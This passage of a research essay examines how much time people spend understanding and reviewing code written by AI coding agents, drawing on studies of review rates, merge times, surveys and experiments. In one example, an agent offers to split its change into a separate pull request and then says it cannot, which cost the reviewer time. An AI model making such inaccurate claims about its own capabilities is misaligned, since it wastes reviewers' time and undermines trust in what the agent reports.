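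In everyday use, a developer can wait several minutes or more for a coding agent to finish a request. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents, agents worked for an average of 6.3 minutes on requests to write code and 3.5 minutes on requests to explain or test it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a few runs of 15 to 25 minutes.

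These waits would distort the older log measures. The Pharo study and the study in China used a five-minute limit, so they would have counted nearly all of a 3.5-minute wait without mouse or keyboard activity as understanding code, but none of a 6.3-minute wait. Anyone repeating those studies with agents would have to record when the agent was running and find out what the developer was doing meanwhile. Otherwise, a figure near 58 or 70 percent wouldn't show that the old shares still hold.

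### Less need to understand, or understanding postponed

These results may mean that AI tools reduce how much of the code a person has to understand. Developers and students got code to pass tests when they could barely explain it, which would have been much harder by hand. AI can also make the rest of the code easier to understand. One developer in the METR trial learned from Cursor about a helper function he hadn't known was in his own project. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a developer returning from paternity leave used agents to catch up on what had changed in the code.

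But in both Oregon State experiments, the researchers had already decided what the program should do and supplied tests for it. At work, someone has to notice the cases that the tests leave out. The experiments also ended within hours, before anyone had to fix or extend the code, so they couldn't show whether the understanding that participants skipped would be needed later.

The other reading is that developers postpone the work of understanding until something breaks or needs changing. *Faster but Not Wiser*, by Qiao and colleagues, cites several studies that tested people later or followed projects for longer. In one by Balepur and colleagues (2026), people who built a web application with a coding agent did better than a comparison group at first, but understood their own code less well. They had no advantage when they later had to extend it without help. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found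 that programmers who had learned an unfamiliar code library with AI did worse on a later test without AI, especially on debugging questions. He and colleagues (2025) found that software projects that adopted an AI coding tool sped up only for the first two months, while their code stayed more complex. However, Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) found similar comprehension with and without AI among developers changing an unfamiliar application.

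The two experiments with later tests show that people lacked understanding when they had to work alone, but not that developers will have to do so. If an agent can also make the next repair, a developer may never need the understanding she skipped, and for a prototype that nobody will maintain, she has probably just saved the time. The increase in complexity is a more direct sign of extra work later, but it doesn't measure how much time anyone spent understanding the code.

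When someone is responsible for the code, using an AI tool seems to postpone the work of understanding it rather than remove it. The maintainers in METR's trial had to meet demanding project standards, and most of them said they read every line the AI wrote, even though they already knew the surrounding code. Those tools were less reliable than today's, so developers may check less now. But even if a more reliable agent makes each change less likely to be wrong, a developer who has to find the wrong ones herself still has to understand the code.

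## Reviewers who do not know the code they review

The person who has to find an agent's mistakes is often not the person who gave it the task. On sites such as GitHub, a developer or an agent submits a change as a pull request. A colleague reviews it by commenting, asking for corrections or approving it, and someone merges it into the shared code. The reviewer did not write the change and may never have worked on the code around it.

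Researchers studied code review long before AI agents existed, but they mostly recorded comments, approvals and waiting times. Those records make it hard to tell how long a reviewer spent reading.

### Reviewing changes written by people

Suppose the developer at the invented online shop had kept her first fix, and no test had failed. A colleague reviewing it would see one changed line in the rounding routine, and the line would look correct. To spot the problem, he would have to know that the invoices depend on the old rounding. Unless he had learned this from earlier work on the invoices, he would have to find and read all the code that uses the routine.

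*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarizes earlier research that found the same difficulty in practice. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) reported that understanding a change in its context was the main difficulty for reviewers at Microsoft. Pascarella and colleagues (2018) found that some of the questions reviewers asked in three projects were about the surrounding code that a change had to fit into.

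Familiarity also affects how useful reviewers' comments are. Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) found that the share of useful comments rose over a reviewer's first year and was lower for changes that touched more files. They also found that reviewers with earlier experience of the same file made useful comments more often. This last result is the best evidence about familiarity, because the first-year rise could also come from people learning how to review.

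Reviewers who did not know the code were common before AI agents. Thongtanunam and colleagues (2016) found that many developers review modules (parts of a program) they have never written code for. Modules with a larger share of such reviewers tended to have more faults after release. This doesn't prove that the reviewers missed the faults, since a module that few people know may also be hard to get right.

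Farrag searched 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for signs that reviewers knew the project beyond the changed code. A program checked whether each comment named something that already existed elsewhere in the project, and 6.5 percent did. In one case, an agent had changed documentation, and the reviewer recommended a function from a file the agent hadn't touched. The odds of such a comment rose by about 35 percent for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, and the pattern was similar for other pull requests in the same projects.

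The true share is probably higher, because the program missed many references. Even an accurate count wouldn't measure how often reviewers need to look beyond the change, because a reviewer who checks other files and finds no problem has no reason to mention them.

Figures for total review time are rough. The 1.3 percent that Meyer and colleagues recorded comes to about six minutes a day, though their tool probably missed much of the reading. The 5 percent in the survey by Kumar and colleagues would be two hours of a 40-hour week.

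Neither study separated the time reviewers spent working out what a change did from the time they spent deciding whether to accept it. Separating them would be difficult, because a reviewer who works out that a function fails on an empty order has understood the code and found a fault at the same time.

### How many of the agents' pull requests people review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted reviews of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub, and were all made to projects with at least 100 stars.

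| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% | – |
| By agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% | 58.8% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| By both | 4,034 | 12.0% | 31.1% |

The paper's text gives 40.34 percent for the last group, but this must be a mistake, because 4,034 of the 12,975 reviewed pull requests is 31.1 percent. People took part in the recorded review of 5,350 pull requests, or about one in six.

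Whether a pull request gets reviewed seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent or a person wrote it. In projects that had pull requests from both, human reviewers took part in 30.1 percent of agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of people's. About 29 percent of the agents' pull requests in these projects had no recorded review. By subtraction, the share in the remaining projects was 74 percent. Those projects may leave people's changes unreviewed just as often, but the comparison between agents and people doesn't include them.

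Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as having "no recorded review", including any that a reviewer had read and approved silently. They also seem to have left out part of the record. They analysed 39,122 comments, which is exactly the number of general discussion comments that Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, report for the same dataset. The dataset also contains 28,875 formal reviews and 26,868 comments attached to particular lines of code.

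Watanabe and colleagues used all three kinds of record and excluded automated accounts. They found feedback on 7,408 of the same 33,596 pull requests, or 22 percent instead of 16. They also dropped 13,781 records with no text, many of which were probably approvals. So people may have looked at well over 22 percent of the agents' pull requests.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses a better measure, the share of pull requests with at least one formal review by someone other than the author. It covers 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for the rest. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it probably came from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code and get little of it reviewed.

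The review rate was lowest for "fleet operators", presumably developers who run many agents at once. It fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

### Longer discussions and fewer questions

When people do comment on agents' code, the discussion is slightly longer. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 GitHub projects and found that reviewers exchange 11.8 percent more rounds over AI-written code.

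A "round" here is a single comment. Conversations that a person started about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so an 11.8 percent increase brings the average to about 1.97, or about one extra comment in every five conversations. The count includes the agent's replies, so the extra comment may not come from the reviewer.

Some of the longer discussions had little to do with understanding code. In one 16-turn discussion, the reviewer lost time because an agent offered to move part of its change into a separate pull request and then said it couldn't create one.

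The comparison also covers far fewer conversations about agents' code (6,519) than about human-written code (116,874). The researchers counted code as agent-written only if an agent's own account had opened the pull request, but Farrag points out that many agents' pull requests come from a developer's account. The "human-written" group must therefore include some agents' code, which could hide part of any real difference.

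When people reviewed human-written code, 31 percent of their first comments were questions meant to clarify the change, its purpose or its design, compared with 17 percent when they reviewed agents' code. A language model sorted the comments, and its labels closely matched a researcher's on a sample of 383.

Agents may write clearer code or explain it better, which would leave reviewers with fewer questions. Reviewers may also see little point in asking an agent for its reasons. But they do instruct AI tools to do things such as fix something or run a test. In the projects that Duma and colleagues compared, such instructions made up 26 percent of people's comments on agents' pull requests and under 2 percent on other pull requests.

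Agents that review code rarely ask such questions. Zhong and colleagues classed more than 95 percent of the agents' comments as reporting defects or suggesting improvements, and about 86 percent of the conversations that agents started ended after one comment. An agent's review may find faults, but the comments on the 7,625 pull requests that only agents reviewed contain no evidence that any person understood the changes.

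### What reviewers say they do

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of these practitioners, 78 percent had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
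| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Ask for clarification of difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite part of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Block approval if they can't verify one part in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

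Reviewers say that when AI wrote the code, they rely more on their own understanding and less on tests or explanations. One wrote that there is nobody to ask what AI-written code was meant to do, so when it looks wrong, "I have to figure it out myself." This supports the second explanation for the drop in questions, that reviewers don't expect a useful answer.

The respondents also ranked eight review activities by time spent. For human-written changes, understanding the intent from the description came first, with an average rank of 2.98. For AI-written changes, its average rank fell to 4.01, behind reasoning about difficult logic, checking tests and inspecting the surrounding code. Running the program moved up from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes to 4.91 for AI-written ones.

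The researchers conclude that comprehension moved down reviewers' priorities and "defensive validation" moved up. But they define comprehension as reading the description and writing feedback, and they count reasoning about logic, inspecting surrounding code and running the program as validation. The studies of programmers' time count those last three activities as comprehension and exclude writing feedback. By that definition, the same answers suggest that reviewers still try to understand AI-written changes but rely more on the code and less on the description.

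The ranks can't show whether reviews take longer, as Rahman and colleagues acknowledge. An activity can move from fifth to third place while the total time rises, falls or stays the same.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) evidently reports other questions from the same survey. The number of respondents, the countries and the recruitment are the same, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Asked what would make them postpone or skip reviewing an AI-written pull request, 46.4 percent chose unfamiliar code that came without context or a rationale. In written answers about how communication had changed, 74 of 195 people described having to reconstruct the purpose of a code change or the project knowledge it lacked.

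Respondents' willingness to accept a change also depended on its type. The researchers asked whether they would accept a change without further explanation if all the automated tests had passed. For low-risk cleanup, 86 percent would accept a person's change and 74 percent an AI's. For a refactoring that supposedly left the program's behaviour unchanged, the figures were 52 and 20 percent, the largest gap among the eight types of change. To check that the behaviour is unchanged, a reviewer has to know how the rest of the program depends on the code, and someone new to the code doesn't know this.

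Seventy-eight percent of respondents said the number of pull requests needing review had increased since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

These answers describe what reviewers believe they do, and people who volunteer for such a survey may have stronger views than most. The question about accepting changes without explanation always covered human-written code first, which may have encouraged people to give contrasting answers. An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues cite, also gives some reason to doubt the answers. The researchers told 385 developers that a proposed revision came from either a person or an AI and found no reliable difference in what they accepted. But the developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

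### A company where output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when reviewers run short of time, which a survey can't show. It follows 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

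The developers reached the target in the tenth month. By then, about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The additional pull requests were also larger, so developers hadn't simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were, and people increasingly approved changes without leaving a comment.

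A reviewer who had been spending two hours a week on reviews would need four hours to give twice as many pull requests the same attention, or more if they were larger. She could also stay at two hours and spend half as long on each. The researchers couldn't tell which happened, because their data came from pull requests and AI tool logs, neither of which records reviewing hours. The increase in silent approvals suggests that reviewers spent less time on each change, but automated reviewers may also have already raised the minor points, leaving people with less to write.

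Developers did not have to undo or repair merged changes more often than before. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found something similar when they compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people in open-source Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely.

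Both results count against the idea that reviewers are letting through much worse code. They don't show that reviewers understood the code, because a correct change causes no problems whether or not anyone reads it.

The company was also a favourable case, since it paid for AI tools without limiting their use, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound. Most of the extra changes were in repositories created since 2022. Hardly any were in older ones, where a reviewer's unfamiliarity with the code would probably matter most.

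### Why the records do not show reading time

Pull requests have exact time stamps, but the time before a merge is not necessarily the time someone spent reviewing, as the fastest merges show. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that developers had merged 28.3 percent of 33,707 pull requests by AI agents within a minute. This table combines their figures with the merge rates and times that Watanabe and colleagues calculated from nearly the same data.

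| Agent | Merged within a minute | Merged at all | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 42.9% | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | – | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | 2.9% | 59.0% | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| Devin | 1.0% | 53.8% | 8 hours 55 minutes |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.1% | 43.0% | 13 hours |

The pull requests merged within a minute had a median of 68 changed lines. Hardly anyone could read that much and check the surrounding code in that time. So a quick merge might mean that the change was easy, that the developer trusted the agent or its tests, or that nobody read the code.

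Some evidence supports the first explanation. The quick merges were smaller than the others, which had a median of 104 changed lines, and they touched important configuration files less often.

About 98 percent of the quick merges came from Codex, and its rate of quick merges was more than 400 times Copilot's. It seems unlikely that Codex users had so many more easy changes or trusted their agent so much more. Perhaps they tended to read the code in the agent's own window and open a pull request only when they were ready to merge it, in which case the measured time would leave out their reading.

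The same problem affects Watanabe and colleagues' conclusion about pull request descriptions. They measured features such as length, headings, lists and code samples, and report that agents with more structured descriptions got faster responses and completed pull requests sooner. Codex was the only agent of the five that used headings and lists frequently, so its fast merges alone could produce the association, though clear descriptions might well help a reviewer. The researchers say that simpler changes or better code could also explain it. The choice of agent accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in the time to the first comment.

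Long waits are also hard to interpret, because thirteen hours can include a night's sleep, a queue of other reviews and several rounds of corrections. He and colleagues measured the time from the first human review or comment to the merge. This excludes the wait for a reviewer, but also the time the reviewer spent reading before first responding.

Suppose one reviewer reads a change for forty minutes, approves it without comment and merges it a minute later. Another glances at a change for twenty seconds, asks about a variable's name, goes to a meeting and approves it two hours later. This is how the two reviews would appear in these studies' measures.

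| | Careful reader | Quick glance |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reading time | 40 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Review according to comments | None | By a person |
| Number of reviews and comments | 1 | 2 |
| Time from first response to merge | 1 minute | 2 hours |

Every measure makes the second review look more thorough. Duma and colleagues used comments to decide whether anyone had reviewed a change. Dao and colleagues defined "review effort" as the number of reviews and comments, and could predict well from a change's size and file types whether it would be in the top fifth for effort. Such predictions may help a project anticipate long discussions, but they don't show how long someone has to spend reading.

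The records also don't show how well the reviewer knew the code. An approval after five minutes could come from the person who wrote the surrounding module or from someone who had never opened it. Researchers could estimate familiarity from each reviewer's earlier changes and reviews, as they did for human-written code. They would still need recordings of the reviewers at work to measure how long they spent reading.

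Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring review time and accuracy with and without evidence that the reviewer can check independently. This would separate the time spent reading a change from the time spent confirming the claims that come with it.

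## Estimating the reading time for an AI agent's change in unfamiliar code

Pull request records don't show how long reviewers spend reading, so for now any estimate has to come from the older studies of programmers. That estimate is only illustrative, because those studies didn't measure how long it takes to review an agent's work.

Let T be the recorded hours a developer would need to make a change by hand, and s the share of those hours spent on understanding, so that understanding takes sT hours. If a reviewer has to understand as much as the developer would have, and then needs V hours to check the change, for example by comparing it with the request, trying unusual inputs and writing comments, the review takes sT + V hours.

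A change with T = 8 hours takes about two working days at the four recorded hours a day in the Chinese study. Understanding takes 5.6 of those hours at the Pharo study's 70 percent, or 4.6 at the Chinese study's 58 percent. If only comprehension inside the code editor counts, which was 20 percent of the recorded time in the Chinese study, it takes 1.6 hours.

These shares are averages over many hours of mixed work, and individual changes vary much more. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, comprehension took between 19 and 97 percent of the time on a change. For an eight-hour change, that would be 1.5 to 7.8 hours.

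There is even less evidence for V. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines in which the researchers had planted problems. Working unaided, the developers took 42 minutes on average and typically found half of the problems. That time includes both understanding the code and checking it, so it doesn't give V separately.

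Company data doesn't help much either. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites a finding by the analytics vendor Faros AI that median time in review was 441.5 percent higher in organizations' periods of highest AI adoption than in their periods of lowest adoption. But time in review can include waiting, so an hour for V is a guess.

### Corrections in both directions

The estimate is too high where the author read code for a purpose the reviewer doesn't share, such as finding where to make the change. The log studies counted searching and clicking as navigation, so s already excludes most of that time, but it includes time spent reading code that turned out to be irrelevant. Ko and colleagues found that developers spent 25 of about 55 minutes looking at such code. A reviewer would avoid some of this reading, though nobody has measured how much, and she may also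 read irrelevant code while looking for code that depends on the change.

Authors also look up how to use libraries. In the Chinese study, developers visited 42.8 percent of the sampled web pages to search for solutions. If their browser time was divided in the same proportions, these searches took 0.9 of the 4.6 hours, and leaving them out would reduce the estimate to 3.7 hours. Another 24.3 percent of the pages were for testing and debugging, and leaving those out too would reduce it to about 3 hours. The page counts come from the study, but the assumption that a reviewer could skip all of this work is conjecture. She might look up a library function to check that the agent used it correctly, or run the program herself.

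The logs also counted an unknown amount of planning as understanding, and a reviewer doesn't have to plan the code.

On the other hand, most people in the log studies probably knew their projects, while the reviewer doesn't know the code, and there is some evidence that unfamiliarity slows review. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a survey by Bacchelli and Bird in which Microsoft developers said they took longer to review files they didn't know well. These are self-reports, and they don't give a usable figure for the extra time.

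Unfamiliarity would raise the total time T as well as the share s. Suppose someone who knows the code spends 4.6 hours understanding it and 3.4 hours on everything else, and a newcomer needs twice as long to understand it. The newcomer then spends 9.2 of 12.6 hours on understanding. The share rises only from 58 to 73 percent, but the reading time doubles. So multiplying a project expert's eight hours by a higher share would still underestimate a newcomer's reading time.

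The reviewer may also have to work out what the agent was trying to do. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found this to be a common complaint among practitioners, but the complaints don't show how many minutes the extra work takes.

Reviewers did spend extra time in an eye-tracking experiment, though not necessarily for that reason. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) describes how 32 practitioners reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Participants looked at the same code for longer when it had the label, up to 60 percent longer for more complex code. The label included an invented prompt, and 14 participants used the prompts in their review. Some of the extra time may therefore have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, and the rest may have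 come from caution about AI.

The downward corrections could take an hour or two off the 4.6-hour estimate, and unfamiliarity could add several hours. For a reviewer entirely new to the code, 4.6 hours is more likely to be too low than too high, but this is a judgement because the two largest corrections have not been measured.

### The limit on time saved

The same share limits how much time an agent can save. Suppose the agent does everything except understanding the code, the developer never waits for it, and the result needs no checking. The developer's time then falls from T to sT, so she works at most 1/s times as fast.

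| Share spent on understanding | Hours of understanding when T = 8 | Greatest possible speed-up (1/s) | Speed-up with one hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 58% | 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |

Using a faster agent, or several at once, can't raise this limit on a person's hours per change as long as someone spends sT hours understanding each change.

In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. At that speed, a change that used to take eight hours leaves 2.7 hours for understanding, checking and writing prompts. If understanding alone used to take 4.6 hours, the developer now spends at least 1.9 fewer hours on it per change. She either understands less of the code, reaches the same understanding faster, or spreads the time spent understanding it over several changes.

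One developer in *Beyond the Prompt*, the 2026 experiment with Copilot as an agent, took the first approach to an extreme and passed 112 of 136 tests without really looking at any files. Spreading out the reading time is more attractive because nobody has to give up any understanding.

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example needs three changes: a fix for the rounding of discounts, support for two discount codes on one order, and a new line on the invoice. Each would take a newcomer eight hours by hand. The newcomer would spend 4.6 of those hours understanding the code, with 3.6 hours spent learning how discounts, rounding and invoices fit together and one hour on the particular change. With an agent, the newcomer avoids the other 3.4 hours of work but spends half an hour checking each change.

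| | By hand | With an agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change | 8.0 hours | 5.1 hours | 1.6 |
| Three changes, a different person for each | 24.0 hours | 15.3 hours | 1.6 |
| Three changes, the same person | 16.8 hours | 8.1 hours | 2.1 |

The agent itself makes the work 2.1 times as fast. The total time falls from 24 hours to 8.1, a factor of three, but part of that saving comes from giving all three changes to one person, which would have saved 7.2 hours without an agent. The factor of 2.1 still exceeds the 1.7 limit because understanding takes a smaller share of the work by hand when one person makes all three changes.

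The case assumes that the reviewer remembers what she learned and that the shared code stays much the same between changes. It also assumes that reviewing a change teaches her as much as writing it would have, which may be wrong. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's edits file by file understood their code better than those who accepted everything automatically, but not as well as the average person who used a chatbot instead of an agent. If reviewing teaches less, the second and third reviews will take longer than in the table.

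### Whether tests, explanations or a small diff can replace understanding

A reviewer doesn't need to understand everything. If an agent corrects the spelling on a button, for example, nobody has to know how the payment system works. The formula allows for this, since sT covers only the reading an author would have done for this one change. But a reviewer may need to understand even less than the author did.

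Reviewers rely on other evidence for riskier changes. In the shop example, an agent changes one line of the rounding routine, and the invoices depend on the old rounding.

| Evidence | What a reviewer can confirm with it | How she could still miss the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | The program gives the expected results in the tested cases | No test covers invoices |
| An explanation | What the change is for and why the agent chose this solution | It describes discounts correctly and leaves out invoices |
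| A small diff (the list of changed lines) | The agent changed only the rounding routine | The invoice code that relies on the routine hasn't changed, so it isn't in the diff |
| An AI review | The reported problems are real, once she has checked them | The AI reviewer didn't notice the problem either |

Wrong changes sometimes pass tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) deals with plausible but wrong patches that a benchmark counts as solved. To rely on tests, a reviewer therefore has to understand the program well enough to know which behaviour they don't cover.

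The experiment by Tufano and colleagues is the most useful one on AI reviews because it measured both the time developers took and the problems they found. Some developers started with a review by GPT-4, and others with a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers presented as an AI's work.

| | Unaided | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
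| Median time | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Planted problems in the typical final review | 50% | 50% | 100% |

GPT-4 is long out of date, but the complete review stands in for a much better tool, and even that saved no time. Developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. They did find more problems with the complete review. With GPT-4's review, they added few of the planted problems it had missed and tended to concentrate on the lines it had mentioned. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings, so the study doesn't prove that AI reviews slow people down.

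Extra material can also slow reviewers down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial at Meta in which reviewers spent 5.5 percent longer looking at a change when they could see AI-generated fixes for the problems they had raised, because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The increase disappeared when the company hid the fixes from reviewers by default.

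Explanations may be different, since they could save the reviewer from reconstructing the intent. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, showed 34 people nine small Python changes. An AI recommended accepting or rejecting each one and gave no reasons, written feedback, or written feedback plus detailed explanations attached to the code.

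| | No reasons | Feedback | Feedback and detailed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per change | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Decisions that matched the AI's advice | 67% | 89% | 77% |

The amount of explanation had no reliable effect on how long participants took, but many probably didn't read it all. The feedback averaged 320 words and the detailed explanations another 473. Reading both at an ordinary speed would take over three minutes, not counting time spent looking at code, and participants averaged less than three minutes for the whole task.

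The AI's advice also always matched the project's decision, so people who followed it blindly would have got a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations help reviewers notice wrong advice or make them more likely to accept it. The higher trust is worrying, although participants who saw the detailed explanations sometimes used them to argue against the advice.

Another way to save time is to show reviewers only the parts of a change that matter most. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that summarizes the intent of a change, scores how far the agent departed from it and highlights the riskiest code. Engineers approved of 90 percent of the intent summaries they rated. But on 208 changes with known problems, the system's top five findings included the location of a real problem only 10 percent of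 the time, so someone who read only the highlighted code would usually have missed the known problems.

Meta also let some authors merge changes that passed the system's checks without a colleague reviewing them first. Engineers had traced no defects to these changes, but they reverted 0.33 percent of them, compared with 0.17 percent of ordinary changes. Authors opted in and the system selected the changes, so the two groups may not be comparable. The rates are also so low that a few reverts could account for the difference.

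Other researchers have tried to make the diff itself easier to follow. In *Rasoi* (2026), developers used visual diffs to check that an agent had changed only what they expected, and one discovered that a part of the system they hadn't known about was involved. *CG-Diff* (2026) arranges changes by which functions call each other, and *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) shows a project as a graph. These tools could help a reviewer find the invoice code. But the seven developers who tried *CG-Diff* were told that the number of problems they found didn't matter, and people who used the *Vibe-GUIDE* graph scored about the same on comprehension as those who didn't.

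Reviewers could also read the record of the agent's session, including its failed attempts. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) found that AI reviewers given these records in various forms found 4 to 7 percentage points more of the known problems than with the diff alone, though the review was sometimes longer. The study didn't include human reviewers, who read far more slowly. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents about alternatives to ordinary pull requests, mostly from companies and open-source projects. Of these, 22 included the complaint that the reasoning behind agents' code gets lost, but none tested whether session records help reviewers find defects.

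The objection is right that many changes need less than sT hours of understanding. But these studies from 2025 and 2026 don't show that reviewers can save time by relying on summaries or explanations and still find as many defects, because none of them measured both time and defects found for people reviewing agents' changes.

### An experiment to replace the estimate

Treude and Baltes plan an experiment that would fill part of this gap. Developers will review agents' changes with the diff alone, with the prompt, with a short summary or with the full session record. The researchers will measure review time, defects found, false alarms and whether developers correctly accept or reject each change. Their outline doesn't include familiarity with the code.

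To measure how familiarity with code affects reading time, researchers need to assign it at random. In ordinary work, the developers who know a module well have often been at the company longest, so a simple comparison would confuse knowledge of the code with general skill. Researchers could take two programs of similar size that no participant has seen. Each developer would spend several days fixing and extending one of them, chosen at random, and then review agents' changes to both. Developers would be less familiar with the code than after years on a project, so the experiment would probably underestimate the effect of familiarity.

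Some of the changes should be correct and others faulty, but all should pass their tests. A reviewer should be able to see some of the mistakes in the changed lines and find others only by reading code elsewhere, as with the invoices. Some explanations should also be wrong, to test whether explanations help people detect bad advice, which Gao and colleagues say their own design couldn't do.

A logging tool would have to record activity in the editor, the browser and documents, as well as when an agent or a test was running. Unlike the older logs, an eye tracker could show whether a developer was looking at the changed lines, at other code or away from the screen during a pause. It couldn't show what she was thinking, so the researchers should also ask her afterwards what else the change affects.

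A separate group, also chosen at random, would make the same changes by hand in the unfamiliar program. The researchers would use this group's logs to measure T and s for unfamiliar code, then compare sT + V with the actual review time in the reviewers' logs. If each reviewer also handled several changes to the same program, the researchers could measure how quickly the reading time falls.

The experiment would need many more reviews than earlier ones. Tufano and colleagues had 24 reviews in each condition, and even a difference of about 14 minutes in average time was too uncertain to be reliable.
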